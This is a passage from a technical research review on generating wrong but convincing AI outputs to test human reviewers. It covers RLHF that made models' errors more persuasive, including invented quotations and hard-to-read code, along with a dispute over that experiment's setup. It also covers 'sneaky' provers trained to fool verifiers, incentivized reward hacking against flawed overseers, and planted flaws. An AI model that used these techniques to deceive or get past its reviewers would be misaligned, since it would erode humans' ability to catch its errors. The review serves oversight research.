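| 0.5 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 1% | 98% |

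The model in the last row is right twice as often as before, and nearly all of its remaining errors pass the tests. Real training only approximates this solution and may favour some passing programs over others, for instance because a trick is easier to learn than how to solve the problem properly.

With a proxy rater that gives graded scores, a looser penalty concentrates the outputs more and more on the highest scores, where the proxy rater may be least reliable. Gao and colleagues measured the result without using people. One large reward model played the part of the human raters, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As training against an imitation went on, the score from the "human" model rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the score's gain over the starting model followed the curve

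d × (a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy rater. The curve peaks when ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when ln d = a/b. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, so the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. Training that goes this far has, according to the fitted curve, thrown away all the approval it gained, though the proxy rater's score looks better than ever.

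An experimenter would therefore want to stop near the peak of human approval. In the same experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early, in that the "human" score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. Still, it suggests that an experimenter could save copies of the model during one long run and choose among them by showing people a few wrong outputs from each. The choice has to be based on wrong outputs because approval of these may peak at a different point in training than approval of all outputs together.

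A very tight penalty can also cause trouble. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that approval also rose and then fell when models were trained directly on human preferences, with no separate proxy rater. Models kept close to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't solve the problem. Stimuli from a tightly restrained run might therefore be little more than longer versions of natural errors, so an experimenter should compare the lengths of the two before concluding that they differ in subtler ways.

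### An experiment with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested the whole procedure on people, using questions about long passages from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS. They reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They started with two models that were small even for 2024. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments and Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs, then trained each model against the proxy raters described above.

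The reviewers for QuALITY were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience reviewed the programs and had ten minutes for each. They could write and run tests, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. The researchers had first hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for the programs, then dismissed those who did badly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model. With less screening, false approval rates might well have been higher.

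Reviewers stated how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps of 25%, and earned more for right verdicts. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as rejection. Reviewers never saw the same question twice and did not know which model had written the output.

| Task and proxy rater | Rise in approval, all outputs | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
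|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups. The false approval rates cover only the questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per setup, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't distort the comparison. If each output received one verdict, the changes of 18 to 24 points have a standard error of roughly seven points, which leaves their exact size uncertain but their direction fairly clear. Between 71% and 90% of the reviewers, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs. The statistical evidence is weakest for the programs (p = 0.049), which had only ten reviewers.

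Carelessness does not explain the results. Reviewers used the full three minutes on QuALITY whichever model had produced the answer. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. They were also more confident in their mistakes when reviewing the trained model's work. On QuALITY, they gave 100% confidence to more of the wrong answers. With programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the reviewers knew how hard the problems were.

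The researchers also trained models using true correctness as the reward instead of a proxy rater's judgment, and had people review 160 of the questions again. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less than the errors of models trained for approval. On QuALITY, these models' arguments were often so unconvincing that reviewers chose "not sure". The proxy rater's reward, rather than training in general, seems to have made the errors persuasive.

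### What the errors looked like

On QuALITY, both the untrained and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model was better at it. One question asked whether redirecting money towards open-access journals would improve publications overall or increase publishers' funds. The trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of economic statistics. The reviewer accepted the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. In other cases, the trained model selectively quoted genuine fragments. It also defended the same answer throughout an argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained model's mistakes about cause and effect were subtler than the untrained model's crude ones.

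After training, the model's wrong programs were more likely to pass the reviewers' particular method of checking. In one case, the trained model's program passed all four of a reviewer's tests, and the reviewer was 100% sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. In another case, the trained model's program passed 32.6% of the full set and the untrained model's passed 58.1%, but the reviewer caught only the untrained model's program. Its clear structure let the reviewer see that it failed to handle one condition. The trained model's program was so hard to follow that the reviewer relied on three tests instead, and it passed all of them.

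Reviewers also tended to look first for code that would crash on unusual inputs. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program used data from the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and the reviewer spotted this easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed five tests. Here, training had removed some of the ordinary mistakes that make faulty code easy to catch.

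### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented these errors as an unintended result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they ran its published code for QuALITY, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The letter varied between runs. The released starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

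They traced this to missing information. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the cut passages with the full ones and judged that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The proxy raters didn't receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model could therefore earn more reward by inventing convincing evidence, but hardly any more by reading carefully.

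The programming setup had milder faults. It cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that reviewers found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment with the faults corrected, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation accounted for most of its effect.

They corrected one setup, QuALITY with the general proxy rater, by giving both the model and the proxy rater the whole passage. Llama-2-7B couldn't take inputs that long, so they replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the proxy rater's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose.

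To separate the effects of these changes, they ran the new model and instructions with the passages cut and hidden again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text had clearly enabled the model to learn. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with the review's claim that the two faults alone caused that pattern. The newer model or the new instructions must have contributed, and nobody has tested which.

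Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors regard the limited information as part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long text either. The first author pointed out that the reviewers in the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues hadn't read the story. Chandna and colleagues object that those reviewers had other help, such as software that marked which quotations were genuine. The original authors also replied that they neither told the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception, and that popular training software often truncates inputs. They accept that where intended deception begins is debatable.

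The review also criticizes the paper for never mentioning these features, which is slightly too strong. An appendix lists what the task-specific proxy rater received, and the passage isn't on the list. But the appendix also omits the passage from the model's inputs, although the model did receive part of it, so few readers would have concluded that the proxy rater didn't receive the passage.

### What the dispute changes for stimuli

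The QuALITY results are now weak evidence that ordinary training makes errors more misleading without anybody intending it. A developer who found that a proxy rater could not see the relevant text would fix the problem, and in the corrected run the model learned to answer correctly. The programming results are still some evidence, because the proxy rater there had what it needed to run its tests and its rule resembled what reviewers actually did. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has happened in deployed products optimized on user feedback. They dispute the size of the effect reported here and object to calling the setup standard.

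An experimenter who only wants wrong outputs that people accept needs to know whether these outputs misled the people who saw them, and they did. The review did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so it gives no reason to doubt this. The people judging the outputs had the full passage on their screens, and the labels came from answer keys and tests that truncation during training doesn't affect. Checking an invented quotation is the same task whether the model learned to invent it through a sensible training process or through a bug.

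The proxy rater's faults affect which errors the stimuli can represent. The QuALITY arguments come from training against a proxy rater that could not look anything up, so they contain fabrications that a search of the passage would expose. They are a fair test of people who review long documents in a hurry. Reviewers with more time, or with software that checks quotations, would probably catch many of the fabrications, and a model trained against such reviewers might learn to mislead in other ways.

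The model from the corrected run still answered 28% of questions wrong, and no one has shown those errors to people. As in the worked example above, accuracy can rise while the remaining errors get harder to catch. Testing for this would require comparing those errors with the untrained model's errors on the same questions, as Wen and colleagues did. That comparison would test ordinary training better than either existing result, and it would also produce stimuli that don't depend on hidden passages.

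### A proxy rater built from changes of opinion

Approval can also be measured by how much a conversation changes someone's opinion, rather than by whether they judge an answer correct. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked people how far they agreed with a political claim before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. They then trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict the change in opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, this proxy rater picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. The model that wrote the replies didn't learn from the proxy rater's scores.

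On open models, the proxy rater increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. The shift for the small Llama-3.1-8B rose from about six points to nine, matching or exceeding that of a much larger commercial model of the time. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. The proxy rater helped much less with models that commercial developers had already trained heavily. It added nothing in one study and 0.8 points in the next. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the proxy rater less to choose from.

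The three studies had almost 77,000 participants in total, so they provide much stronger evidence that such a proxy rater can work on new people than the smaller experiments on error detection do. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, although nobody had asked for inaccuracy. But the participants weren't looking for mistakes, and many of the opinions were about questions with no correct answer. An experimenter could borrow the method by training a proxy rater on whether reviewers accepted outputs known to be wrong. This would directly target the first row of the table of rewards, but it would require many more verdicts on errors than any of the detection experiments has collected.

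### Training compared with selection

Selection usually takes less compute than training for a few hundred stimuli. Chandna and colleagues report that each training run with whole passages occupied eight A100 graphics processors for about three days, or 576 processor-hours, for a model with only eight billion parameters. Once trained, the model needs fewer samples per stimulus. If 28% of its outputs are wrong, finding a wrong one takes 3.6 samples on average, while best-of-16 selection at the same error rate takes 57. Training therefore becomes more attractive when an experiment needs a very large number of stimuli.

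Training also requires the ability to modify the model. Outsiders often can't modify the strongest commercial models, but they can sample their outputs and select among them. Hackenburg and colleagues were in this position with most of their commercial models. For studying a large capability gap between the model and its reviewers, errors selected from a very strong model may be more useful than errors trained into a weak one.

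The number of flawed outputs is harder to predict with training than with selection, because training can remove the errors the experimenter wants to collect. It removes more of them when the proxy rater judges correctness more accurately, and fewer when the rater is lenient. One of the models Yue and Vance trained with a lenient judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it trained on the answer key. Some of their other runs ended with a model that said "I don't know" to everything, which left no wrong answers to collect. An experimenter can avoid this by giving no reward for declining to answer.

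Distance from the starting model is a poor basis for comparing how much approval reinforcement learning and best-of-N gain. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-N for the same gain, because some of the movement had no bearing on the reward. The two methods looked more alike at equal scores from the proxy rater. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the proxy score and the simulated human score, but its simulated human score reached a higher peak. An experimenter who wants to test how well people catch each method's errors should therefore compare wrong outputs with equal proxy scores.

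Neither selection nor training lets the experimenter specify the flaw. With selection, the experimenter can read the candidates and see how the judge scored each one, but training changes everything the model writes and may have unwanted side effects, such as making the model answer B to almost every question. Reviewers who saw many of these answers might start to distrust B without noticing a bad argument. The experimenter has to look for such patterns before showing the outputs to anyone, and can balance them out by choosing which questions to use.

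Some regularities, however, are the reason to train a model at all. Yue and Vance tested what carries over from training questions to new ones, using a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35 to 36% on new questions, the same as chance, because the model had memorized particular errors. Form did carry over, since training against a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. The answers in these experiments were short facts, and nobody tested the errors on people, but the distinction fits what happened with the programs. Unlike a particular false date, a tangled style or a confident quotation can help a wrong answer to any question.

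An experimenter who collects errors from the training questions will find more outputs that suit the proxy rater, including some that it rewarded for accidental reasons. Errors on new questions are better evidence that the model has learned a general way of getting past reviewers.

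## Training a model to be both wrong and convincing

A model trained only for approval may learn to fool its judge, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton found with language-model judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. But it gets just as much reward for a correct answer that the judge likes, and a more capable model makes fewer errors for the experimenter to collect. The alternative is to reward wrong answers directly, using the reward A(y) − λC(y) from the start of the report, where A(y) is the judge's approval, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for being correct.

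Sometimes the model can't produce an output that is both wrong and convincing, and λ then determines whether it earns more by being convincing or by being wrong. A correct output with full approval earns 1 − λ, while a wrong output that the judge fully rejects earns 0. The correct output therefore earns more when λ is below 1, but when λ is above 1, any wrong output earns more than any correct one.

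### What the payment buys

In the earlier example, 30% of the model's programs are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the two visible tests, and 50% fail those tests. With β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, fixed at 0.5, raising λ changes the ideal result of training as follows.

| λ | Correct | Wrong, passes | Wrong, fails | Share of wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
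| 0 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 53% | 18% | 75% |
| 1 | 13% | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| 2 | 2% | 73% | 25% | 75% |

The last column never changes because λ lowers the reward only for correct outputs, so it doesn't affect how wrong outputs compare with one another. In the ideal solution, rewarding wrongness makes errors more common but no more convincing. Only a looser penalty (a smaller β) would make them more convincing.

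This still helps a lot when the starting model is accurate. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time and half of its errors pass the tests. Training for approval alone at β = 0.5 leaves about one convincing error in every 100 samples, and setting λ = 2 raises that to one in three.

Real training falls short of the ideal, so the size of the penalty for correct outputs may also affect how convincing the errors are. The algorithm learns only from outputs the model produces, so a model that is wrong once in 100 outputs gets almost no practice at making errors look right, while one that is usually wrong gets plenty. But if the penalty is very large, the model can get most of the available reward by being wrong in any way, and it may be slow to learn to make its errors convincing.

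### The sneaky prover

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to be wrong and convincing as part of an effort to make its solutions to grade-school mathematics problems easier to check. They adapted a game from Anil and colleagues (2021), in which a prover writes solutions and a verifier, usually a much smaller model, scores them. In the "helpful" role, the prover earns reward when the verifier accepts a correct solution, and in the "sneaky" role, when it accepts an incorrect one. A single model plays both roles, and its instructions specify which one. In the sneaky role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and warned that obvious flaws will get negative feedback.

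The verifier judges solutions but isn't a proxy rater, because it learns from the answer key and not from human verdicts. At the start of each round, the researchers train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problems. At first, these solutions all come from the starting prover. In later rounds, the researchers replace some of them with solutions from earlier rounds' provers, so the verifier learns from the tricks that worked on earlier verifiers.

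The researchers then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the main run, they stopped each round once the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Both models start the next round from their original weights, and only the collection of solutions changes. The two models train on separate sets of problems, so neither can benefit from having memorized the other's problems.

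Kirchner and colleagues prove that if a prover could be any function, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them while rejecting every wrong solution that any prover could write. (In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds.) This would be ideal for oversight, but flawed outputs for testing people need to come from before the game reaches that point. The most useful errors presumably come from late rounds, when the verifier has become hard to fool but the sneaky prover can still fool it.

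### Convincingness first or wrongness first

Kirchner and colleagues tried two main rewards, which differ in whether the prover should prioritize being wrong or being convincing when it can't be both. The first prioritizes being convincing. In the sneaky role, the prover writes several solutions to a problem, and the researchers subtract the group's average from each verifier score. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether right or wrong. Above the average, a wrong solution gets its score, and a correct one gets minus its score.

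The second reward gives the prover more reason to be wrong than to convince the verifier. A wrong solution earns whatever score the verifier gives it, while a correct one gets −2, which is lower than practically any score the verifier gives.

| Sneaky solution | Verifier's score | Reward, convincingness first | Reward, wrongness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
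| Correct, fairly convincing | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −1.4 | −1 | −2 |

Both rewards rank the first solution highest, but they order the second and third differently. The first reward ranks a clumsy error below a fairly convincing correct solution, as a λ below 1 would in the formula above. The second always ranks the error higher, as a λ above 1 would.

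Only the second reward fits the researchers' theorem, which requires every solution that suits the role to earn more than every solution that doesn't, but training with it went worse. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, but its solutions became convincing more slowly than under the first reward. A healthy game should also get harder for the sneaky prover as the verifier improves. With the first reward, the prover needed more and more training steps to catch up with the helpful role's scores. With the second, the number of steps fell between the first and third rounds and did not start to rise until the fifth.

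Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles came to write in different styles. If the prover can earn most of its reward just by being wrong, it may learn to write wrong solutions in a style very different from that of its helpful ones. The verifier can then label most of its training solutions correctly from style alone, so it learns to recognize the style rather than check the mathematics. To test this, the researchers trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. With the convincingness-first reward, the model was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. With the wrongness-first reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout.

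This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the first reward and reused it for the second, which they note may have needed different settings or more rounds. They also didn't show people the solutions produced with the second reward. The fault they describe comes from how the two players develop together, so it doesn't necessarily affect an experimenter whose judge is fixed. The researchers used the wrongness-first reward as one of their attacks on finished verifiers and considered it a strong one.

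Reviewers who see many outputs could learn to recognize a sneaky style, just as the verifier did, which would inflate their catch rate. Before recruiting reviewers, an experimenter can run the same test as Kirchner and colleagues by training a small classifier to separate the wrong stimuli from the correct outputs that will accompany them. If the classifier succeeds easily, that is a warning that reviewers might learn to tell them apart by style too.

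### How the flaws changed

Early in the game, high-scoring wrong solutions could be absurd. In one problem, Alex had sold 60% of his 120 glasses of lemonade, and the task was to find how many were left. The solution included speculation about his motives and relatives before concluding that 120 glasses "would only be 40%". By the third round, a solution about painting an apartment correctly added the room areas to get 1,150 square feet and used the correct coverage of 400 square feet per gallon, but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Since paint comes in whole gallons, this raised the purchase from three gallons to four, and the rest of the solution followed correctly from the mistake.

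To measure the change, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The lowest rating within a wrong solution stayed very low in every round, so wrong solutions still contained a step that GPT-4 could recognize as bad. The average rating rose, which means the rest of the solution became sounder.

Some late flaws were obvious. Another high-scoring solution from the third round had to count the days from November 1 to February 28. It stated that November has 11 days, subtracted 11 from 28 to get 14, and divided 70 by 75 to get 16.67. Most people would reject this at a glance. The verifier missed some errors that people would catch, and training produced those along with the useful ones, which people also miss.

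There is little human evidence on sneaky solutions. Kirchner and colleagues showed them to ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. The contractors judged a fairly high share correctly, but the share fell from round to round, as expected if the flaws were getting harder to see. The researchers call this pilot potentially flawed. The contractors judged all the solutions from one round before moving on to the next, over the course of a month, so the data can't separate the effect of the round from the effect of the contractors' experience. If they got tired or bored, their accuracy would have fallen even with equally obvious flaws. If they got better with practice, the true effect is larger than the one observed.

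The main human experiment avoided the problem, but it didn't include the sneaky prover. The researchers recruited 75 contractors, gave them 45 seconds per solution, assigned solutions at random and limited each person to four hours of work. After excluding four people whose answers were no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds, while training for correctness alone had made solutions harder to judge. So some of what makes an argument hard for a small verifier to check does seem to make it hard for people too. That makes it more plausible that errors that get past the verifier will also get past people, but the direct evidence for this still comes from the pilot.

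An experimenter repeating the test would also have to check what the label measures. The answer key only shows whether the final number is right, whereas the contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A solution that reaches the right number through a bad step counts as correct in the key, even though a reviewer would be right to reject it.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to supply flawed examples for training critics, which are models that point out errors in other models' work. The prover can produce subtle errors in large numbers, but the same gap remains, because the answer key doesn't show where each error is. To reward a critic for finding the error, a person or a stronger model would still have to mark the bad step.

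### How strong the verifier should be

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. The researchers varied the verifier's size relative to the prover's, measuring size by the computation used in pretraining.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; weak provers with hard-to-follow solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The normal course of the game, much the same across the range |
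| Equal | Accurate provers with hard-to-follow solutions; the verifier does not get harder to fool |

The smallest verifier accepted near-gibberish. One problem asked for the age of a man whose daughter is three times as old as a three-year-old and a fifth as old as he is. The solution repeated a line about introducing some useful notations and ended with a total of 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model below a certain ability may be unable to verify a solution. For the equal-sized verifier, they suggest that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, so the verifier never gains an advantage. They had tuned the game for a verifier of 1/1,000, so they can't rule out that better settings would have worked in both cases.

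Within the workable range, a stronger verifier can leave the experimenter without convincing wrong solutions to show reviewers. The researchers trained new, sneaky-only provers against the verifiers from each round. An attack with either main reward counted as successful if at least 95% of the new prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful role's correct solutions. After the first round, no attack on verifiers of 1/100 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers of 1/1,000 remained beatable until the fifth round, at least when the attack used the convincingness-first reward or a reward based only on the verifier's score.

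A verifier used to make stimuli should be weak enough to fool but strong enough to reject nonsense. These experiments don't directly show how large it should be, because that depends on how it compares with the people who will review the outputs, and Kirchner and colleagues chose their size range to get readable solutions. The problems also had short, fairly standardized solutions and no longer challenge the best models, so the limits on verifier size could be different for harder tasks.

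### A word game with a known score

In the prover-verifier game, a solution is either right or wrong. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the word game Codenames to study outputs that vary in how bad they are, and it scores both quality and approval exactly.

Each game has six good words and four bad ones. The model gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses words from most to least similar to the clue until it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed by then. An overseer predicts this score, and the model's reward is based on that prediction. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, so it sometimes rates a clue too highly. A biased overseer halves the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words, which has nearly the same effect. A lazy overseer ignores two of the good words and rates clues too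 low.

The incentive to mislead has no effect where the flawed overseer agrees with a faultless reference overseer. With R_o for the flawed overseer's score, R_r for the reference overseer's and α for the strength of the incentive, a simple formula with this property is

R_o + α(R_o − R_r).

When the scores are equal, the bracket is zero and the reward is just R_o. Each point by which the flawed overseer overrates a clue adds a bonus of α. Rearranged, the formula is

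(1 + α) × [R_o − λR_r], with λ = α/(1 + α),

which is the reward from the start of this section in another guise. An α of 0.75 corresponds to a λ of 0.43. However large α gets, λ stays below 1, so this form always puts convincingness first.

The condition about agreement affects how much the model learns in training. *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* uses the weighted score described under best-of-N selection, (1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score. When the two judges agree, this equals (1 − 2ε) times their common score. The scaling does no harm in selection as long as ε is below one half, because the outputs keep their order. In training, however, the reward is weighed against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward shrinks and the penalty doesn't, the model learns less, even where there is nothing to exploit. An earlier version of the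 word-game researchers' reward also failed the condition and gave worse results even when the overseer was faultless.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and compared it with a best-of-N search over possible clues. The table shows average scores for the trained model on 4,096 random games and for the search, each without the incentive and with an incentive of 0.75.

| Clue-giver and overseer | True score | Overseer's score |
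|---|---|---|
| Trained model, negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 4.22 → 4.00 |
| Trained model, biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 4.26 → 3.94 |
| Trained model, lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 2.40 → 2.30 |
| Best-of-N search, negligent | 2.16 → 1.12 | 4.16 → 3.83 |
| Best-of-N search, lazy | 2.85 → 1.58 | 2.18 → 1.56 |

With the negligent overseer, the incentive lowered the trained model's true score by more than a third and its approval by only 5%. But even without the incentive, the overseer overrated the clues by 1.44 points, because the model had trained on the overseer's scores. The incentive widened the gap to 2.27 points. A smaller flaw in the overseer left more room to lower the true score without losing much approval. When the overseer ignored only one bad word, an incentive of 0.375 cut the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's score by about 0.05.

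With the negligent overseer, the search's true score fell by 1.04 points and the trained model's by 1.05. The search ended lower, at 1.12, because it started lower. The researchers describe the search as much more sensitive to the incentive, which doesn't quite fit these results but does fit those for the lazy overseer, where the search lost 1.27 points and the model 0.35. They suggest that the search can exploit random quirks in the guessing program's measure of similarity. The search also had an easier task, since it could check every candidate's true score before choosing, while the trained model had to produce a bad clue without looking anything up.

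Because the lazy overseer underrates clues, the incentive couldn't lead to outputs that it overrated. The model's clues got worse, which brought their quality closer to the overseer's low ratings and made those ratings more accurate, with 66% exactly right instead of 49%. Such outputs are no use for testing whether a reviewer can be misled. In the comments on *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a reader proposed rewarding the model for minimizing the reference score and penalizing it only when the overseer's score drops below a set floor. The reader expected this to exploit the lazy overseer too. This reward would work well for making test outputs, because the experimenter could set the floor at the level of approval that a typical good output gets, and training would then look for the worst output that still reaches it.

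With the incentive switched on, the true score rose before it began to fall, apparently because the model learned to give decent clues before it learned to give misleading ones. A training run that ends early may therefore yield mostly good outputs.

Helping the overseer weakened the incentive's effect. In one arrangement, a second model criticized each clue by naming a bad word that the program might guess too early, and the overseer only had to judge the criticisms. The negligent overseer no longer had to search for bad words itself, and the incentive lowered the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87. The same reader doubted how far this result applies outside the game. In the game, the best criticism always names the bad word closest to the clue, so a critic can't win with a persuasive but mistaken objection, as one could in an ordinary argument. The author replied that the biased overseer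 may cover this case, since it can misjudge how close a word is. With that overseer, the incentive still lowered the true score from 2.60 to 2.40 despite the criticism.

### Giving the model the right answer

The sneaky prover is given only the problem, so to be sure of avoiding the correct answer, it must in effect solve the problem first and then argue convincingly for a different answer. If it solves the problem incorrectly, the answer it then argues for may turn out to be correct. Training penalizes that solution even if it was skillfully written to mislead. This makes the reward noisy, and the noise should be greatest on problems at the limit of the model's ability.

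Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, removed this burden by splitting the prover's work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer. A translator then writes a solution for the verifier to check. In the "faithful" role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution easy to verify. In the "sneaky" role, it receives the correct answer along with the solver's work and must argue for a different answer. It can follow the solver's reasoning if that contains a persuasive mistake, or invent a flaw. Either way, it can ensure its answer is wrong by checking that the number differs from the correct one, so it only has to work on being convincing.

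Kim and Lee's reward for the sneaky role is stricter than either of the earlier ones. A correct solution gets −2, as does a wrong one that doesn't score above its group's average. In the example with four solutions, only the first would be rewarded. Such a large penalty for correct solutions might have slowed the original sneaky prover down, but a model that has been told the answer can easily avoid it.

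The translators were versions of Llama-2-7B, the verifier was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were again grade-school mathematics. The sneaky translator took more steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first, so the verifier was getting harder to fool. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and was right on 56.9% of new problems, almost exactly as often as the solver. When Kim and Lee ran a version of the original game with the same models, the helpful prover was right on only 22.3% of them. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer in that version too, because training had otherwise been too slow. This suggests that giving the sneaky prover the answer helps, but they also changed how they scaled the verifier's scores to speed up training, and they didn't test the two changes separately.

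The sneaky translator doesn't need to find the answer, so an experimenter could use it on problems that the model can't solve, as long as someone has the solution. The flawed outputs could then come from harder tasks than the sneaky prover could handle alone. It is unknown how hard these outputs are for people to catch, because Kim and Lee's experiments had no human reviewers.

One of their examples shows what training changed. A librarian recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total number of books, which is 168. Before training, the sneaky translator calculated 126 for today, interrupted itself to add yesterday's 42, then added 42 again to reach 210, and ended by remarking how convinced the verifier would be. After eight rounds, it correctly worked out 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then gave 126 as the answer. The faithful translator's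 solution from the same round has the same two steps and then states 168 without showing the addition, so the two solutions differ mainly in the final number. The untrained solver, which had not been asked to be wrong, had also answered 126.

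## Flaws planted by people and by red-team models

Unlike selection and training, planting lets the experimenter choose the flaw. A person or a red-team model (a model instructed or trained to play the adversary in a test) then puts it into the output. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Start from an output that the reference label counts as correct.
2. Specify the error: what should go wrong, under what circumstances, and how much harm it should do.
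3. Have a person or a model insert the error and record where it is.
4. Confirm that the error is real, for example with a hidden test that the original passes and the altered version fails.
5. Run the altered versions past a judge and discard those in which it catches the flaw.

The original has to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer might reject the altered version for an older mistake and miss the planted one. Confirming the planted error matters too, because an edit can look harmful without making the output wrong. In the programming example above, the correct solution was `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. Changing it to `return sorted(set(xs), reverse=True)[1]` reverses the sort order but also counts from the other end. The result is the same for every list, so a reviewer who approves the change has made no mistake.

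Only the last step makes a planted flaw approval-optimized, because without it the flaw would reach the reviewers regardless of its judge score. A planter who writes four versions and passes on the one a judge scores highest is doing best-of-4 selection. The expected gain in approval is therefore 1.03 × r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and human approval among those versions.

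### Summaries written to mislead

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used planted flaws to test whether a model's criticisms help people review text. A contractor read a passage, wrote a question about one aspect of it, and wrote an honest summary and a misleading one. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that readers would take a long time to discover. The researchers asked for severe flaws of different kinds, including statements that contradict the passage and omissions of important details. The contractor also wrote down what was wrong, usually a single flaw.

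Other contractors, who hadn't seen the passage before, then listed as many faults in the summary as they could find, with no time limit. The writer of each misleading summary checked whether the reviewers had found the intended flaw. The reviewers found it 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they could see eight criticisms from a model, each with a standard error of about five percentage points. The 27% figure doesn't depend on any model, but the 45% figure is little guide to how much models could help reviewers now, because models have improved enormously since 2022.

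Nobody screened these summaries with a judge, and reviewers still found only 27% of the intended flaws. People can evidently plant flaws that other people overlook, at least in text that takes a while to read. However, reviewers might have rejected more than 27% of the summaries, because some who missed the intended flaw would have had another good reason to reject the summary. Unaided reviewers made an average of 0.62 valid criticisms per misleading summary, including 0.18 that raised something new.

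### Bugs that a critic missed

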